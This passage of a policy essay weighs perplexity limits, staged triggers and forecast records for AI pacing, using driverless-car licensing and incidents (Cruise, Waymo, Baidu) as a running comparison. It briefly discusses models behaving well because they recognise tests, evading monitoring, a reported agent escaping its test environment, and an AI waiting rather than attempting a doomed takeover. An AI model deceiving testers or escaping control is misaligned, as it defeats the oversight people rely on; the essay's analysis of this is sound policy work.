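A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, producing both a false alarm and a miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes from OpenAI's own data that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have missed most of the development of reasoning models.

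Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell apart from ordinary changes in training.

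Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, each with a summed −ln p of 91. If one splits the text into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.51, and only the first is near Pachocki's window. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes this difference, and Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could easily make a shared test text.

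The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to people's worries but harder to take. When METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic, much of the evidence that the company later redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A trigger set at a doubled pace of progress would fall in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Computing power is easy to count, but Anthropic trained most of this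 year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, some with far less, so a trigger at that level would miss them.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do good if a reasonable third party enforced it. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and use them all at once when it ended. They answer that the limit would still give people more time, and that this build-up would make it harmful overall only if the later burst of progress did more harm than the delay did good. Their answer is probably right for a first limit that people expect to revise. A permanent limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around, and Pachocki's own wording already allows for other measurements.

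### Where staged plans can fail

If Ord is right that the uncertainty about advanced AI will last until the events happen, a staged plan could leave a government watching its indicators until it is too late to act. But a trigger only needs to move the probability across the threshold for acting, even if much of the uncertainty remains.

One of the regulator's advisers puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000, and the threshold for delay is 1 in 10,000. If dangerous systems fail a test 95% of the time and safe ones fail it 5% of the time, a failure is 19 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, a failure then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 19, and a pass divides them by 19. Both advisers' estimates would be above the threshold after a failure, so both would favour delay, and below it after a pass, so both would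 favour release. They can therefore agree now to act on the test result, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

Such a test is hard to find. Nobody has a set of catastrophically dangerous systems on which to measure the 95%, and a capable model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as perplexity falls. This objection is therefore strong where the harm depends on an AI deceiving its testers, and weaker for abilities that a model has no reason to hide.

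Tests also saturate, as METR's did, and then they can no longer show that a model is below a limit. A staged plan can deal with that by making saturation a trigger, much as Anthropic's policy did with a capability that the company couldn't rule out. That gives developers a reason to fund harder tests, because otherwise they have to treat every new model as dangerous.

Small pilots are bad at finding rare failures, whatever triggers the city chooses. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the fleet has a fault that could disable many cars at once, and the conditions that set it off occur one year in ten. Even a faulty fleet would have a 90% chance of getting through the pilot year without an incident, so a clean year lowers the chance of a fault only from 4% to 3.6%. The city would learn more by creating the dangerous conditions on a test track. It can also limit the damage by sending each software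 update to a few cars first. Some failures appear only at scale, such as thousands of stopped cars blocking ambulances, so the city should keep its triggers in place after the licence widens.

The last problem is political, because by the time a trigger goes off, a company has bought its cars and passengers rely on them. After the eleventh crash, the company may argue that one of the injuries wasn't serious, or that a human driver caused two of the crashes. AI developers must also consider their rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Altman and Brockman want shared rules for the same reason. They wrote that pausing the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its test environment, came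 "at a real competitive cost".

The best protection is to make the cautious outcome happen by default. The city can issue a pilot licence that expires after a year and grant a wider one only if the fleet has had ten crashes or fewer. Anyone who wants to ignore the trigger then has to do so publicly. The city should define a serious crash before the pilot and have someone other than the company count them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar for AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through his principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators who work inside the companies with an employee's access.

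Renegotiating a trigger is sometimes right, though. A government that had set a perplexity limit in 2023 would have had good reason to change it once reinforcement learning began to produce most of the gains. A government could allow revisions on fixed dates but bar them once a developer's results are available.

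## Leaving the numbers out, and the record of the forecasts

Each of the four positions so far relies on a forecast somewhere, if only to set a trigger or decide which cases to consider. Under the fifth, a government adopts only measures it can justify without a forecast. A city could require crash reports, a remote stop switch and full liability insurance, which are worth having whatever the fleet's rate ratio turns out to be.

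### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object specifically to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

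One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar drivers, and choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

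Forecasters can also use a tested theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, and forecasters disagree. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few changed their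 minds. A follow-up study traced many disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI, so new evidence about AI may not resolve them.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something unlike any past event. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of scoring probability forecasts, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

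The argument from legitimacy is harder to answer. Some policies, such as a ban on publishing a model's weights, place heavy burdens on particular people, and a government owes those people an explanation. It can't give them one if nobody can say where the 3% came from. The figure makes a guess look like a measurement, which officials then reduce to a vague feeling. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the risk at 15% and considered herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

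### What a decision implies

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states it. The city can require crash reports and a stop switch, but it still has to approve or refuse the company's application. If it cares only about serious crashes, refusing makes sense only if it expects a rate ratio above 1. Even the insurance requirement depends on a forecast, because an insurer has to set the premium.

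The same reply applies to the advice against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay pointed out that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either, and that policies should also do good on balance if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a defensible rule for a liberal state, but it amounts to demanding a higher probability before acting, and how much higher should depend on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the restriction is. A regulator who wants to delay one release for a month needs less proof than one who wants to ban open models.

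Stating the probability also lets other people score it, and the figure of a hundred million forecasts is too pessimistic about that. It depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, most of which have nothing to do with rare events. Suppose they answer the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%. The better forecaster then gains an average of 0.0025 points per question, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the number of questions needed is about

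(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

A government could collect enough forecasts about bank failures or industrial accidents to find out which forecasters exaggerate. But it would still learn little about anyone's skill at predicting an AI catastrophe, so the main obstacle is the lack of a reference class for such catastrophes.

Another comment on the essay points out that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, a problem that no scoring rule solves. For an asteroid, they can compare the risk when nobody acts with the risk when somebody tries to deflect it. AI has no clear baseline for such a comparison, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, so that people will buy them. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of 3% would therefore not be enough to judge a restriction.

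None of these objections applies to crash rates. Human drivers are a reference class for driverless cars, the Poisson model has a long record in road safety, and results arrive within months. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Time horizons belong in this group. The date of the first Automated Coder is a harder case, because forecasters extrapolate it from things they can measure but will see only one result.

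### Scoring a range

The simplest test of a forecaster's intervals is their coverage. Her 90% intervals should contain the true value nine times out of ten. But coverage alone is easy to game. She could give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that is sure to miss, and her coverage would be exactly 90%.

The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an 80% interval it is

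score = width of the interval + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

A lower score is better. Suppose two forecasters each give an 80% interval for the number of serious crashes a fleet will have next year.

| 80% interval | Score if the result is 40 | Score if it is 50 | Score if it is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| 35 to 45 | 10 | 60 | 260 |

With a multiplier of 10, forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the 80% interval they actually believe. Raising the top of the interval by one crash always adds one penalty point, and it removes ten whenever the result is higher than that. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of a higher result is above 10%, and the top of an 80% interval should be where that chance reaches 10%. For a 60% interval, which leaves 20% at each end, the multiplier is 5.

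### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval was about 15 to 40 hours. She reached the median by extending the trend since 2019, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and adding a little because progress seemed to have sped up.

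Cotra's 60% interval was too narrow even before new results came in. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, spanned a factor of 11, which on a log scale corresponds to a 60% interval spanning a factor of roughly 2.8. Cotra's interval for a measurement almost a year later spanned a factor of 2.7, which left practically no room for uncertainty about progress.

Seven weeks later Cotra wrote that the forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

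The result so far is between her two forecasts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at the top of the January interval. One more doubling by the end of December would take it to 80 hours, above that interval but below the March guess. METR has changed its tasks since January, so the comparison is approximate.

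Measuring width in doublings suits a quantity that grows this way. Cotra's January interval is 1.4 doublings wide, so it scores 1.4 if the year ends at 40 hours and 6.4 if it ends at 80. An interval of 10 to 90 hours would score 3.2 in either case. The wider interval would score better unless the year ends close to where the trend is now.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, compared several groups of forecasters in October. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes his own forecasts, most of which he made for a panel that also included superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public.

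| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (a hard mathematics benchmark), end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming benchmark), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Interval included the result | 5.7% |
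| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion, for frontier AI | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five results came in above the typical forecast. By Todd's count, three fell inside his own intervals and two, the benchmark scores, fell outside because he expected slower progress. Two of the three hits, on the time horizon and revenue, were for dates that had not yet arrived. Five forecasts are also too few to measure how often his intervals contain the result. A forecaster with well-calibrated 80% intervals would still get three or fewer hits out of five about 26% of the time.

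The direction of the errors is more informative than the count. All five medians were too low, but these aren't five independent errors, because faster progress in AI raises all five numbers at once. If they were independent, and each median was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all five being too low would be 1 in 32. The table mainly shows one large underestimate of how fast AI would progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

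Forecasters did worse still on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a $1 million award. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at 5%. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September. This fits the pattern in the table, although an event with a 5% chance should sometimes happen.

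In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. Progress was 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but even that scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

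Todd chose which questions to discuss, and he has an interest in showing that the optimists were right. He also reports a success for the other side, in that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

This record weakens two of the sceptics' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but the superforecasters predicted AI capabilities less accurately. They also suspect that enthusiasm leads AI researchers to exaggerate, but most researchers underestimated progress in capabilities. Neither point establishes how dangerous AI is, because faster progress is not the same as a higher chance of extinction.

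The chance of extinction also depends on politics, which even good technical forecasters have predicted poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a story about 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves, then agents, and was roughly right about the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. A forecast of catastrophe requires both technical and political predictions, so its interval should be wider than the technical record alone would suggest.

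A regulator could reasonably respond to all this by moving forecasts somewhat towards faster progress, but Cotra's March guess shows that this correction can go too far.

### The gap between benchmarks and use

A forecaster can be right about a measurement that turns out to mean less than people thought. METR's intervals held up when it revised its tasks in January, with most of the new estimates falling inside the old intervals. But those intervals describe how an agent would do on other tasks like METR's, which differ from real work.

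Ramez Naam's comparison gives a sense of how much benchmark results differ from AI companies' internal data. He converted scores on a general index of AI capability to METR's scale, which gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios are 33 and 41, as mentioned earlier.

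OpenAI's own results allow a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. We can fit METR's success curve to the shares for two ranges of task length, treating tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
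|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure for OpenAI looks about right. However, both are extrapolations, because the shortest tasks in the table take two hours.

The 50% horizon is a better guide because it lies within the range of the data. It still differs from METR's working week by a factor of about 18, but it doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly therefore depends on using 80% reliability, where the fit shows almost no improvement since March.

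OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of that growth may have come from their learning what agents are good at.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the two sides are not counting the same hours. METR's human testers know little about the project they are working on, and METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert who does the work every day would need. If insiders are three times as fast, the factor of 18 falls to 6. But ErnestScribbler found that METR had erred in not allowing for its human testers' failed attempts, and that correcting this would raise AI models' horizons by 28–47%, which would widen the gap.

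The tasks also differ in how much people are involved. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained and never require an agent to go back and forth with a person. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. If the same was true in October, counting assisted successes would raise the 35% to 70% or more. A company that wants to know whether agents save time should count assisted successes, while a regulator worried about agents working unsupervised should leave them out.

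Naam lists three objections from critics: his capability index may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he looked at, and some of the tasks in the internal data may be impossible. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, removing them raises the implied 80% horizon for October from 16 to 33 minutes. If 20% are impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80% on the full set.

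OpenAI's public statements give a more favourable impression than its success rates. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" by the deadline it set a year earlier. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day is compatible with that definition, which sets no minimum success rate. An official reading the announcement could easily expect something much more reliable.

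Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Kapoor was unsurprised that models do worse on open-ended work, and he welcomed METR's attempt to test this. Models are improving at open-ended work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

How much the gap matters depends on the harm. A labour ministry should focus on reliability on messy tasks, since an employer can't replace a worker with an agent that fails half the time. An agency worried about hacking should give more weight to the benchmarks, because an attacker can run an agent a hundred times, needs only one success, and can tell from the software's response which attempt worked.

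### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now produce forecasts themselves. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Answering 50% to everything scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The best specialised systems score 68.8, superforecasters 68.9, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose language models a little over 61.

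The tie is less exact than it looks because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems answer different ones today. ForecastBench adjusts statistically for difficulty, but it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it is collecting new human forecasts. Alexander also mentions AI success in the Metaculus Cup, a separate forecasting competition, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend only on that adjustment.

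A cheap forecast as good as a superforecaster's would be very useful to a regulator. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A city could instead ask an AI system for a 90% interval each month when crash reports came in, and score the intervals as results arrived.

But regulators mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how many serious crashes there will be if the city grants the licence. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved since then but are still behind top superforecasters, and they expect results from a new test in a few months.

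Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because cities with wide roads and mild weather may be more likely to license driverless fleets and would have fewer crashes anyway. The city wants to know what the licence itself would change, but nobody can observe the same city both with and without the fleet. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Success in the game would be encouraging but weak evidence of skill at predicting the effects of a law.

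AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress, which they have underestimated along with the best human forecasters. Both groups gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. A government that used AI forecasters to decide when to prepare for advanced AI would probably repeat the errors in Todd's table.

Harford points out that officials also learn from making a forecast, because they have to argue with experts about what might happen and why. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Officials who get a finished number from an AI system don't have that argument with experts, and they will find it harder to explain the number to the people their decision affects.

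## Where the positions part

The five positions lead to five different answers about the same fleet. The first row of the table lists them, and each later row changes one of the first row's conditions.

| Condition | Expected outcome | Unfavourable end | Holds up across the range | In stages | Without the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city's forecast, 0.1 to 2.5 | License | Refuse | License 37.5% | Pilot, stop at 11 crashes | Safeguards only |
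| Interval of 0.02 to 0.5 | License | License | License 100% | License | Safeguards only |
| Same median, interval of 0.05 to 5 | Refuse | Refuse | License 19% | Pilot, stop at 10 | Safeguards only |
| City can withdraw a licence quickly | License | Refuse | License 37.5% | License for a year, then review | Safeguards only |
| An added crash counts twice as much as a prevented one | Refuse | Refuse | License 23% | Pilot, stop at 10 | Safeguards only |
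| 5% chance each year of a shared fault that causes 500 serious crashes | Refuse | Refuse | License 27% | Pilot, stop at 8 | Safeguards only |

The safeguards in the last column are crash reports, a remote stop switch and liability insurance.

When the whole interval lies below 1, every position that uses the forecast grants the licence. Otherwise, the decision based on the expected outcome is the easiest to reverse. It favours the licence by a margin of 19 crashes a year, so a wider interval, a heavier weight on added crashes or a shared fault is enough to reverse it. A city that acts on the unfavourable end of the interval already refuses the licence, so none of these changes affects its decision.

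The first and fourth positions disagree mainly about which options the city has. The first column treats the licence as a yes-or-no choice, but a city that minimises expected loss would often prefer the pilot if the company offered one. With the interval of 0.05 to 5, refusing leaves 100 serious crashes a year, while a city that knew the fleet's true rate ratio could expect 55. Knowing the ratio would therefore reduce expected crashes by 45 a year, compared with 25 under the original forecast.

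### Taking a licence back

California has shown how fast a regulator can withdraw permission. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had a permit for 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. The city had asked the state to let such services expand only in steps, and only after meeting safety requirements (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, 2023). In August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) halved the number of cars (NACS, *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco*, 2023).

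On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and trapped the pedestrian. Twenty-two days later, the California DMV immediately suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Local broadcaster KQED reported that Cruise had not disclosed full details of the crash. The suspension had no end date, though Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Cruise stopped its driverless taxis across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

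The department moved faster in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from California's freeways five days after the second of two incidents there. The order did not affect the company's service on ordinary streets, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

A fleet with a rate ratio of 2.5 would add about nine serious crashes to the city in 22 days and 175 in 14 months. A city that could act as fast as California did could therefore accept the risk of trying the whole fleet. But the city's fleet would replace all its traffic, whereas San Francisco did not depend on its few hundred taxis. The city could test whether it can manage without the fleet by ordering a day without it before granting a permanent licence. A regulator also can't act on facts that a company withholds, so the licence should require the company to hand over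 the full recording of any serious crash within days.

No such test is possible for published model weights, because the developer can't delete other people's copies. Some people value open models for exactly this reason, since no company or government can take them away. Reversibility matters a great deal to the arithmetic, though. Suppose a model brings a net benefit of $1 billion a year if it is safe and a net loss of $100 billion a year if it is not, and would stay in use for five years. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it after a month, a dangerous model costs $8.3 billion. Release then has a positive expected value as long as the chance of danger is below 38%:

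5 / (5 + 8.3) = 0.38

If the developer publishes the weights, a dangerous model costs $500 billion, and the threshold falls to 5 / 505, or about 1%. Someone who minimises expected loss will then be nearly as strict as someone who acts on the unfavourable end of the interval.

### One fault in every car

The city's forecast treats crashes as independent events, but cars that run the same software can all go wrong for the same reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a software release in August 2025 that changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other vehicles would do. After the change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All 3,067 cars with that software had the fault.

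Waymo replaced the software in November 2025 and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the regulator came after the fix.

Much the same happened on freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated all 3,871 affected cars and began returning to them in late June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more closed-lane incidents from October to 9 November. They caused no collisions or injuries either, but Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and its remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

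An average failure rate doesn't show whether faults are separate or shared. If each of 4,488 cars has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, four or five fail on an average day, and the chance that 20 or more fail on the same day is below one in ten million. If the cars instead share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 4,488 fail on that day. The difference affects expected loss only if a thousand failures at once do more than a thousand times the harm of one.

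During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

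A simple queueing model shows how suddenly this can happen. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average response time is

1 / (requests the staff can answer per minute − requests arriving per minute)

Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 5 arrive each minute, a response takes 12 seconds on average, and if 9 arrive, it takes a minute. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by two every minute, and after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. A fleet a tenth of the size might never have a queue, so a small pilot would be safer than its share of the traffic suggests and could not reveal the problem.

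Stopping is often sensible for one car that loses its connection, but it is dangerous when a hundred do it on a city's main roads. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck in them for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars had lost contact with the company's computers, and their stopping caused several rear-end collisions (数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), in Chinese). China then stopped issuing robotaxi licences nationwide, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported, and lifted the freeze by late July. A draft national standard would require cars to cope without remote help when the connection fails.

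A city can learn a lot about shared faults before it grants a licence. It can cut the connection to a group of cars as a test and ask how many cars each remote operator handles. Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors that number. The city can also license two companies with separate software, though this helps less if both rely on the same phone network.

The severity of the worst shared fault is much harder to estimate. Neither the school-bus fault nor the autumn freeway incidents caused a collision. But with only two cases, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next such fault causes one is 78%. The same worry applies to AI agents, because copies of one model share its weaknesses, and an attacker who finds an input that misleads one copy can usually try it on the others.

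### Warnings before the harm

Driverless cars usually show some warning signs before they cause serious harm. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first school-bus incident on 22 September 2025, within days of the new software's wide release, and the company began installing its fix six weeks later. Before any car had hit a child, later incidents showed that the fix might be inadequate. A city with good triggers can learn from events like these without waiting for serious crashes.

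Evidence about deaths takes far longer to accumulate. More driving produces it sooner but exposes more people to risk in the meantime. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that estimates of the mileage needed assume no software update ever adds a defect, but the school-bus release introduced one.

Loss of control over an advanced AI system might come with no warning, so that the decisive evidence is the catastrophe itself. Let q be the chance that the next incident is the catastrophe, rather than something smaller that people notice and survive. If q stays the same, the chance of getting at least n smaller incidents first is

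(1 − q)^n

There is a 90% chance of at least ten warnings if q is 1%, but only a 25% chance of at least two if q is 50%.

People who favour staged plans generally think q is small. They expect weaker systems to try things and fail where we can see them. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment, so failures short of catastrophe do occur. Others reply that an AI capable of taking control could also recognise an attempt that was bound to fail and would wait, so the failures we observe come from systems that were never the main danger.

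Past incidents provide only limited evidence about q, the probability that an incident is catastrophic. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior for q and then sees ten incidents, none of them catastrophic, gets a posterior mean of 1/12, or about 8%. That figure applies to the next incident only if the system behind it resembles the earlier ones. The old record is weaker evidence about a much more capable model, just as a driverless car's record is weaker evidence once the car gets new software.

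Experiments could help somewhat. Researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden aim and measure how often monitors catch a small violation before a large one. Good results would strengthen the case for acting in stages, although a planted aim may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident. Until there are such results, triggers for advanced AI should depend on what a system can do, because waiting for harm might leave no chance to respond.

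### Harm permitted and harm left in place

Respondents to a survey published in the journal *Risk Analysis* wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The worldwide rate is 17.4 road deaths per 100,000, so that standard would mean a rate of about three to five. Some regulators had suggested that twice as safe might be enough.

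The city's fleet has only a 17% to 24% chance of meeting the public's standard. Waymo already meets that standard on serious crashes, with a rate ratio between 0.01 and 0.15, but its record on deaths is still too short to judge.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, relate such demands to a distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. But that belief can be correct for most drivers at once. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other nine tenths have a crash rate only 0.56 times the average. A careful driver might reasonably compare the fleet with her own rate, and there is a 46% chance that the fleet is worse than that, compared with 24% for the average driver. (She would also gain from having fewer reckless drivers around her, which this comparison leaves out.)

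The city could respond to the public by giving more weight to harm it permits than to harm it leaves in place by refusing a licence. The weight needed to change the expected-loss verdict from a licence to a refusal depends on which crashes it applies to. If it applies only to the crashes that a dangerous fleet adds to today's 100, the verdict changes at a weight of about 1.8. If it applies to every crash the fleet causes, because the city licensed the cars, a weight of 1.24 is enough. Demanding that cars be four to five times as safe amounts to giving every crash the fleet causes a weight of four to five.

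Giving some extra weight to injuries caused by the autonomous fleet is defensible. The fleet will injure some people whom human drivers would not have, and many of the people it injures will be pedestrians who never chose to ride in it. A government also shares responsibility for a machine it licenses in a way that it doesn't for every careless driver.

But the people who would be hurt after a refusal didn't consent to that either, and the government owes them the same protection. We think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others, but licensing a fleet is more like choosing a speed limit, because it changes everyone's risk without singling anyone out to be sacrificed. A weight of four or five is very hard to justify on these grounds. If the city knew the fleet's rate ratio was 0.3, such a weight would lead it to refuse, and the refusal would cause 70 more serious crashes every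 year.

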